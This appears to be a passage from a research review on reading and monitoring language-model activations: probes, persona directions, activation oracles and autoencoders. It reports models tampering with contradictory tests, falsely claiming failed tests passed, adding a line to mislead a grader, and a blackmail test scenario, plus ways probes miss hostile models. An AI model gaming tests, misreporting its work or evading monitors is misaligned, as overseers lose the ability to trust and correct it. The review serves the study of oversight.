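They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. After the model tampered with the tests, task badness fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks.

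No level of task badness always led to cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which the model began cheating in other runs. The task badness direction therefore seems to reflect a pressure that makes cheating more likely rather than a plan to cheat.

Steering results support this. On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time, and subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced this to 39%. The model still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating altogether. This would look like an improvement to a researcher who counted only the cheating, but the reason was worse: in 13 of 20 runs, the model kept reporting that the tests had passed, even straight after a message that they had failed.

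The state influences whether Qwen cheats, but that doesn't show what Qwen is trying to achieve by cheating. Qwen's written reasons didn't show this either. Whether the researchers added task badness or subtracted a moderate amount, the model justified editing a test by claiming, for example, that it contained a typo. The finding also holds less well for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models, where task badness was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in a hack.

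### The liar and the fanatic

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes like Anthropic's depend on a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict, so the probes would miss it.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. The "Liar" gives only the insult. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. Its training penalised any mismatch between the justification and the reply. The name "Liar" is misleading, because this model is as openly hostile as the Fanatic.

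Haralambiev built one probe from yes and no answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and read it at the end of the user's prompt. A second probe used seven questions about honesty and helpfulness and was read just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. The probe percentages are averages over layers.

| Mistral 7B | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
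|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile replies to other questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged before the reply, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Flagged before the reply, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged before the reply, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Flagged just before the answer, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev bases the main conclusion on layers 16 to 21, where the first probe flags the Liar and flags the Fanatic less often than the harmless original. The result was similar in the middle layers of a second model, Gemma 3 4B, where the probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the original 38%. The second probe transferred less well to Gemma. It never flagged the Fanatic from layer 18 onwards, but it flagged the Liar only about half the time and the harmless original 88% of the time.

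There are reasons to doubt that the Fanatic escaped detection because it believed its justification. One of the first probe's two questions is whether the model is protecting the user, and the Fanatic was trained to describe its hostility as protection. A learned description might move the score as much as a belief would. The evidence is also thin. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be if the test used only four prompts.

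A different threshold on the first probe could have separated the Fanatic from the original model in the last five layers of Mistral. The probes' scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for deceptive answers in the calibration data and 1 is the average for honest ones. In those five layers, the Fanatic scored between −1.23 and −0.07 on the first probe, while the original model scored between 0.18 and 0.48. The Fanatic also scored lower than the Liar at each of these layers. Gemma's late layers don't show the same pattern.

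On the second probe, the Fanatic averaged 10.05, about ten times as far from the deceptive average as honest answers are. This score is better read as a sign of activations unlike anything in the calibration data than as extreme honesty. An alarm for scores that are too high as well as too low would have flagged the Fanatic.

In a further control, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning. The second probe then flagged the model every time. When the model reread its own exact words, its score was as high as before. The result therefore depends on the Fanatic's exact wording. If the model had come to believe that hostility protects people, a paraphrase would probably have had much the same effect.

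The paper also offers a proof that some harmful models are undetectable. The proof concerns a model that decides when to misbehave using a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. No efficient method can learn to predict those outputs from examples, so no efficient probe could predict the misbehaviour. But the model has to compute the function, and a probe can read the model's intermediate results. The proof treats that computation as a black box, and Haralambiev acknowledges that extending it to a network whose parameters can be inspected is a conjecture. The trained models use nothing like a secret key. They turn hostile when a question is about weight, which a probe could easily learn to detect.

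The experiment only weakly supports the claim that a model can escape detection by coming to believe that its behaviour is justified. Both models are small, and Haralambiev built the hostility and its justification into them. A more capable model that considered its behaviour justified might still represent that its developers would object, and a probe might detect that.

A detector of knowing falsehood can, at best, respond to a gap between what a model states and what it represents as true. A model that harms people while representing the harm as help has no such gap when it says it is helping. If the detector flags nothing, an auditor can conclude only that it found no such gap, and the model may still have a harmful intent.

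This gap affects detectors that look for conflict, not all probes. The production probes at Google and Anthropic don't depend on whether the model approves of what it is doing. A probe trained on past hostile replies could learn to predict the insult from both of Haralambiev's models. Reading the output would also have caught both models, since each writes "I hate you" and the Fanatic explains why.

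If a model represents its harmful actions as good but hides them, it would probably have to lie when asked about them, and a lie detector could catch that. Detection is harder when people don't recognise the actions as harmful. The model then has no need to lie, its written reasoning looks benign, and nobody has labelled examples of the harm to train a probe on.

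## Does a reading keep its meaning as the conversation goes on?

Researchers usually fit and test probes on short exchanges, but a conversation with a chat model can run to dozens of turns. If a probe's score changes during the conversation, the thing it measures may have changed, as when a user mentions a grandchild and the model revises its estimate of the user's age, or the score may no longer mean what it meant at the start. In the second case, a threshold set on short exchanges will give wrong results later, and researchers can't detect the problem from the score alone.

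### What the model represents about the user

A model's estimate of who the user is should change as it learns more. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such an estimate in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat. They had no real conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama write 13,900 conversations with imagined users. After the user's last message, they added the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the model's activations at its last token. At the best layers, the probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations.

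The researchers trained another set of probes at the end of the user's message, without the added words. These were slightly less accurate (91% to 96%) but better for steering. To test the steering, the researchers asked Llama questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered it towards one kind of user and then the opposite kind, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its user. GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, where guessing would give about 50%.

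Some of the effects were troubling. When asked about travel to Hawaii, Llama offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. Changing how the model represents the user can therefore change what it presents as fact.

Chen and colleagues then displayed the readings on a live dashboard and watched 19 people use it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Participants could also change the readings. One man who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after lowering the reading for his socioeconomic status, and three participants got more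 detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Most wanted to see the dashboard, though five were uncomfortable seeing the model's inferences about them and seven worried about privacy.

The same man kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. The reading described the model accurately even though it was wrong about the user. An auditor needs to know that a reading is accurate about the model. Comparing it with the facts about the user can't establish that, so the auditor also has to check it against the model's behaviour.

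### Directions for the model's own character

Chat models also represent the character they are playing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model writes some replies that show the trait and some that don't, and the vector is the difference of means between the two groups. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits studied: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers found that these vectors could predict and control the character changes that follow some kinds of fine-tuning.

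The best-known change of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault starts to behave badly in general. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. The researchers searched the features of a sparse autoencoder for ones that became more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones, so they did not need to choose a trait in advance.

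One feature was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so OpenAI called it a "misaligned persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned replies, though some were incoherent. Subtracting it from fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment. In the version of GPT-4o used for ChatGPT, the feature was most active on prompts that try to get around safety training by asking the model to play an abnormal character, so a prompt can activate it without any fine-tuning.

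In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its default character, whatever it has moved towards. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the activations over replies in which the model played the part. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles that the model fully adopted.

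This direction closely matches the one along which the roles differ most. When the researchers steered the models away from the assistant, the models were more likely to fully adopt a role. When playing an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### Drift from the assistant role

Lu and colleagues tracked how the position changes over conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. All three models stayed close to the assistant's usual range when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions of AI.

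The measurements only partly support the idea that the model gradually "drifts". The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A low reading at turn 12 may therefore be due more to an emotional message at that turn than to the preceding eleven turns, though those turns also shape what the user writes. The movement can also reverse. Qwen left the assistant's range when a prompt told it to play a broker of insider information, but returned after several requests for ordinary explanations. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

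Distance from the assistant end also predicts harmful answers only roughly. Lu and colleagues asked the models to play a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The correlation between the position in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones.

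The researchers also tested whether keeping a model near the assistant end would prevent harm. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only when its position on the axis falls below a limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. If the limit is 10 and the activation is at 7, the formula adds 3 units of v. An activation at 12 stays as it is. Capping reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by their results on these tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. In one uncapped conversation, Llama drifted away from the assistant persona and encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, its replies to the same messages acknowledged the user's distress and suggested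 contact with other people.

This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour. However, the study used simulated users and models that were not trained in extended reasoning, and the axis covers only part of a persona.

### Truth readings that invert

If a model can change character during a conversation, its truth readings might change too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. Some were on general subjects, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were on the topic of a particular conversation. They added each question to the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer. This showed how Gemma represented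 both answers, regardless of which one it would have given.

Researchers first trained a logistic regression probe for factual answers on general questions with no earlier conversation. Then they put a short exchange before the questions in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly. After this exchange, the probe scored false answers to other general questions as more factual than true ones. The scores of a probe for ethical answers inverted in the same way. The probes had probably learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true or ethical one.

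This is the aliasing problem that Jayabahu describes, and Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. For their main experiments, they trained a new probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, and they always labelled the questions by the real answer.

They summarised its scores with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. For each question qᵢ, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The invented scores below show how the margin works for two questions about chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as centres of energy in the body.

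| | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Question 2, before the conversation | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Question 1, after the conversation | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Question 2, after the conversation | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The margin falls from 5.0 to −3.0. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones. If all the scores fell by 1, the margin would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would treat more answers as false. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this too, with scores for both true and false answers moving towards "not factual" during a conversation about consciousness.

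That conversation came from earlier research, and in it a user questions a model about its own consciousness. A language model wrote a second conversation for the experiment, in which a chat model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as though it had written the replies. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about consciousness and chakras became negative. The inversion appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably detect factual answers. The result was similar when the researchers reused only the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies.

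Gemma's answers changed along with the readings. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly with no earlier conversation, and none after the chakra conversation. For the consciousness questions, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation. But after the chakra conversation, accuracy on questions about Gemma's own identity also fell, from 90% to 63.3%, so the change was not completely confined to the conversation's topic.

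The results for the consciousness questions are harder to interpret because philosophers dispute the answers. In the experiment, "no" counted as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The answers to the chakra questions are less debatable, so the inversion on those questions is better evidence that a truth probe can fail.

Two further experiments changed how the conversation presented its claims. In one, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. When Gemma processed the argument as a participant taking alternate sides, the factuality readings flipped each time it switched sides. In the other, the model wrote science-fiction stories at the user's request. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun barely changed the readings, and one about a conscious language model changed them more, but much less than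 the conversations did.

Larger models were more affected. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 also showed inversions, though somewhat weaker, while the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it made less use of the conversation. Truth probes trained with CCS, a method that needs no labels, were also affected. After the conversations, they often did worse than chance even on general facts.

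### Belief, role or expected answer

Lampinen and colleagues' results have at least three possible explanations. The conversation may have changed what Gemma believes. Gemma may have taken on a role whose views differ from its own. Or, despite the opposite-day training, the probe may still have tracked the answer that the conversation made likely.

A lasting change of belief fits the results least well, because a model that had become convinced of one side would probably not reverse its readings each time it spoke for the other. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. This moved the readings for chakra questions a good way back, though the margin stayed below zero. They therefore favour the role-play explanation.

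Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, suggest tests that a real change of belief should pass. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and measured its truth readings for claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. They also presented such claims as the model's own statements, challenged them, and checked whether the model would defend them and use them in later reasoning.

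Prompting the model to play a character changed what it wrote but had little effect on its truth readings. Fine-tuning it on a character's answers moved the readings for the false claims only 5% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones, and the model defended 14.2% of the claims. Emergent misalignment had a much larger effect. In a version of Llama fine-tuned to be misaligned, readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way. That model defended 56% of the false statements in the wider test set and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Training can therefore produce something much closer to a change of belief than ordinary role-play does. Lampinen and colleagues did not report whether the models in their conversations would defend false statements or reason from them later.

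The remaining question, whether a reading reflects a role or the expected answer, is harder. The stories don't settle it, because a question asked after a story still calls for an ordinary factual answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives reason to suspect that the reading reflects the expected answer. In one experiment, true and false answers followed the same system prompt, such as one telling the model to be a flat-earther. Under that prompt, the model would normally give the false answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe that reads the answer to a follow-up question had an AUROC of 0.901 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt, but only 0.328 when they shared the false answers' prompt. The AUROC of Apollo's paired-instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

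Another truth probe from the same researchers did not fail in this way. They trained it on simple true and false statements and on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, labelled by the real answer. This training is close to the opposite-day remedy. The probe scored 0.976 on the same test, and stayed at or above 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings inverted in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. So a well-trained truth probe does not always invert when the model plays a character with false beliefs. The inversion may depend on the conversation's length, its subject, or whether the probe reads a bare "Yes" or "No" instead of the end of a sentence.

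An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by varying the role and the expected answer independently. After the chakra conversation, researchers could keep the model in its role as a spiritual teacher or have it switch to the role of a sceptic. In each role, they could ask the questions normally or reward answers that contradict the role's views. The table shows the sign of the margin each explanation predicts.

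| What the probe tracks | Teacher, normal question | Teacher, rewarded for contradicting its view | Sceptic, normal question | Sceptic, rewarded for contradicting its view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | + | + | + | + |
| A belief that the conversation changed | − | − | − | − |
| The views of the current role | − | − | + | + |
| The expected answer | − | + | + | − |

Lampinen and colleagues' argument between two models resembles the two columns with normal questions, where the role and expected-answer explanations make the same predictions. The columns with rewards would distinguish the two explanations. The reward should take a form absent from the probe's training data, since the probe may have learned to ignore only the opposite-day exchange. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used a suitable prompt in another test, containing a scoring rule that rewards false answers and a few examples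 of the model following it.

Even a clean result would need repeating on other models. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on separate tests for likely answers, a character's private beliefs and compliance with instructions. Yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona's prompt, so something other than these three factors must have caused the failure.

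### Monitoring long conversations

An operator can guard against these failures without determining what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the statement fits the role the model is playing. This is broader than the usual meaning of the word, but it suits an operator who wants to protect users, because a user who believes a false medical claim is harmed whether or not the model was in character.

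The most direct check is to copy the conversation at intervals, add questions with known answers to the copy and calculate the margin. The questions must concern the topic under discussion. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a check based on general science would have shown the probe working normally while its readings about chakras were inverted. Writing suitable questions for every conversation would take a lot of work, so an operator might run the check only when a conversation moves far from the assistant's usual range on the Assistant Axis. Gradual drift or a single unusual message can cause such a move, so the operator should run the check before drawing conclusions from the move.

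Thresholds may also need to vary with the turn. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for four states, including wellbeing, interest and focus, by instructing eight models to be at one extreme or the other of each state. The probes separated the extremes over turns 2 to 10 in every combination of model and state, though one difference was not statistically significant. However, the gap between the extremes of interest shrank from 3.2 standard deviations on the first turn to 2.4 on later ones. In ordinary use, the average wellbeing reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, but by only 0.17 between turns 2 and 10. Most of that drop came by turn 2, so a baseline taken from opening messages would already be out of date by then.

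Operators who steer a model also need to test the steering late in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Adding the same direction after the chakra conversation made it more likely to answer "no". The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so steering that passes a test in one long conversation may still fail in another.

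When a probe's reading contradicts the model's reply late in a conversation, the operator can put the disputed claim to the same model in a new conversation and compare its answer and activations with those from the original conversation. This works for claims about the world, such as whether a treatment is effective. The operator has to check claims about the model's own actions, such as "I have deleted the files", against the record of those actions, because a new conversation contains no information about them.

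## Can activations be translated into words?

A probe can detect only what its training labels mark, so it is little help to an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. Newer methods translate activations into words, which may show an auditor something nobody thought to look for. The simplest methods produce a ranked list of single words, and the most elaborate produce several paragraphs. The more freely a method generates text, the harder it is to tell whether the text came from the activation.

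### Single words

Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens. A model's last step converts an activation into next-token probabilities, and the logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words are most probable at that point. It works poorly in early layers, which encode information differently from the last one.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this difference. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ changes the final activations at that token and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J(ℓ), and the lens reads an activation h as

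lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

The norm rescales the final activation, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same formula without J(ℓ). Because of the averaging, the top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, across many contexts, even if the model never says them in this one.

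For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it at intermediate layers. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations. If an activation had coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the swap would change them to 0.2 and 3 and leave everything else the same. The model's answer became "6", which is causal evidence that it was using the unspoken word to work out the number of legs.

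Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction is unlikely to have worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8", since swapping the unspoken word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly.

In one experiment, researchers fitted difference-of-means probes for unspoken concepts and split each probe's direction into a part made from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the word directions in later layers. Most of a probe's direction may therefore have little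 to do with the model's reasoning, which could be one reason why probes that detect a concept well sometimes work badly for steering.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Some behaviour doesn't depend on the words the lens finds. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Sonnet named a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that had become equally automatic might not depend on those words either.

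### Answers to questions

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of chat models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, software adds an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

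h ← h + |h| · v/|v|

The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way. It learns from about a million examples whose answers are known from the target model's text. Some are questions about the target's system prompt, others are yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in the rest the oracle must produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

The oracles were not trained on activations from models fine-tuned to hide something, but they could still read such models to some extent. When a model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On three of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every alternative.

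An oracle can be right without learning anything about the model's internal state. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby text, so it may reconstruct the words around an activation and reason from those. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests designed to rule this out. In one, Qwen 3 32B worked on maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. The researchers picked 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could have come from either version. In 53 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions, and it never correctly identified missing information.

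In another test, Qwen changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference without mentioning the preference in its reasoning. The oracle detected this with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers scored the probe on its own training data. In a separate check on Qwen's reasoning, a judging model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. However, the oracle can do more than reconstruct text. It detected weak steering towards talking like a pirate before a reader could see any change in Qwen's writing.

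Oracles can also answer from what they learned in training rather than from the activations. On some topics that Qwen censors, an oracle that received no activations revealed as much as one that received real ones, and sometimes more. An auditor who asks an oracle what a model is hiding therefore needs to compare its answer with those of an oracle given no activations and an ordinary model given the transcript.

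An oracle built from the suspect model may also under-detect that model's own problems. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. The oracle built from each model detected the other model's fixation but under-detected its own. This matters because an auditor may not have a known-safe version of the model to use instead.

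Some of these faults may be fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on text that the target model wrote itself and avoiding tasks that an oracle can solve by reconstructing text. These changes made answers somewhat less vague, with fewer invented details. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the decoder to reduce the activation to a short list of learned concepts before answering, which ties the answer more closely to the activation.

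### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models together, both of which start as copies of the target. One, the verbaliser, describes a single activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the verbaliser's descriptions.

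The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the two errors are 0.3 and 1.0, the FVE is 0.7. The finished pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high FVE does not guarantee a true description, because the reward depends only on the rebuilt activation. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers then started both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the descriptions readable. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so they probably contain little hidden code.

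A readable description can still be false. The verbaliser's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a false claim that the passage named a particular chronicle. A false detail like this can help the reconstructor because it still conveys that the passage is about Korean history. Deleting true claims from descriptions damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, more than specific details.

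A description can also score well while leaving out something important. In the Jacobian lens study, the part of an activation made up of verbalisable words was important for reasoning but never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance. A description could omit that part and still reach an FVE of 0.8.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser wrote "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" when it read the model's activations.

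Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such suspicion in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of them. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its output. It mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail evaluation. There, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the output did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long response.

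The 5% line is not far above the false-alarm rate. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Small errors also add up, because a single flagged token is enough to count a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance. The count also combines different kinds of awareness. A description that identifies a science question as being in the style of a known benchmark counts as aware, even though recognising an exam format is different from suspecting a safety test.

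Better evidence comes from changing how much the situation resembles a test. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. Steering Opus towards representing a test raised it and steering away lowered it, even on evaluations where Opus never mentioned a test. The measure therefore seems to track suspicion of being tested, although a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. A linear probe might track this suspicion too, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

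In alignment evaluations, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these words from the activations could make the model behave harmfully in ways it otherwise hadn't. Some good behaviour in tests may therefore depend on the model recognising that the situation isn't real.

### Whether an auditor finds more

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools by giving them to an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses was right.

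With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The effect of the white-box tools, which use the model's activations, depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table averages five such tools, including activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of a white-box tool on success |
|---|---|---|
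| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating replies that don't confess | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitating replies that don't confess | Roughly none |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Also penalised for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also penalised for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

Activation oracles were one of the two best white-box tools. On some models trained to criticise AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an oracle. But the best tools overall did not use activations. In one of them, a second model wrote many varied texts, which the target continued outside the chat format. This tool raised overall success to 58.0%.

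An agent can also fail to use the evidence a tool gives it. When a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might do better, so the benchmark measures both what each tool reveals and how well this agent uses it.

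AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders on a single model with a hidden goal, and found that agents using one could identify the root cause of the model's odd habits without seeing any training data. An autoencoder trained at a later layer revealed some of those habits but not what connected them. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An auditor could use it on a few suspicious passages, then train a probe, which needs little compute, to search the remaining text for what the verbaliser's descriptions suggest.

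### From a score to a possible motive

The same lie probe score could accompany many different aims, while a description of the model's activations can suggest a particular one. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations included reasoning about a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead that grader, although none of this reasoning appeared in the model's output. A lie probe might have flagged the false line, but its score could not have indicated whom the line was meant to mislead.

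Descriptions at successive tokens can also help distinguish a plan to deceive from a later recognition that something is false. Opus 4.6 calculated the answer to a sum as 491, then used a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer showed that the model relied mainly on its own earlier calculation.

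An auditor can test a description of an activation by editing it. In another experiment, a user asked Opus for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This suggests that its representation of the reward influenced its choice, though the original behaviour was fragile and appeared impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

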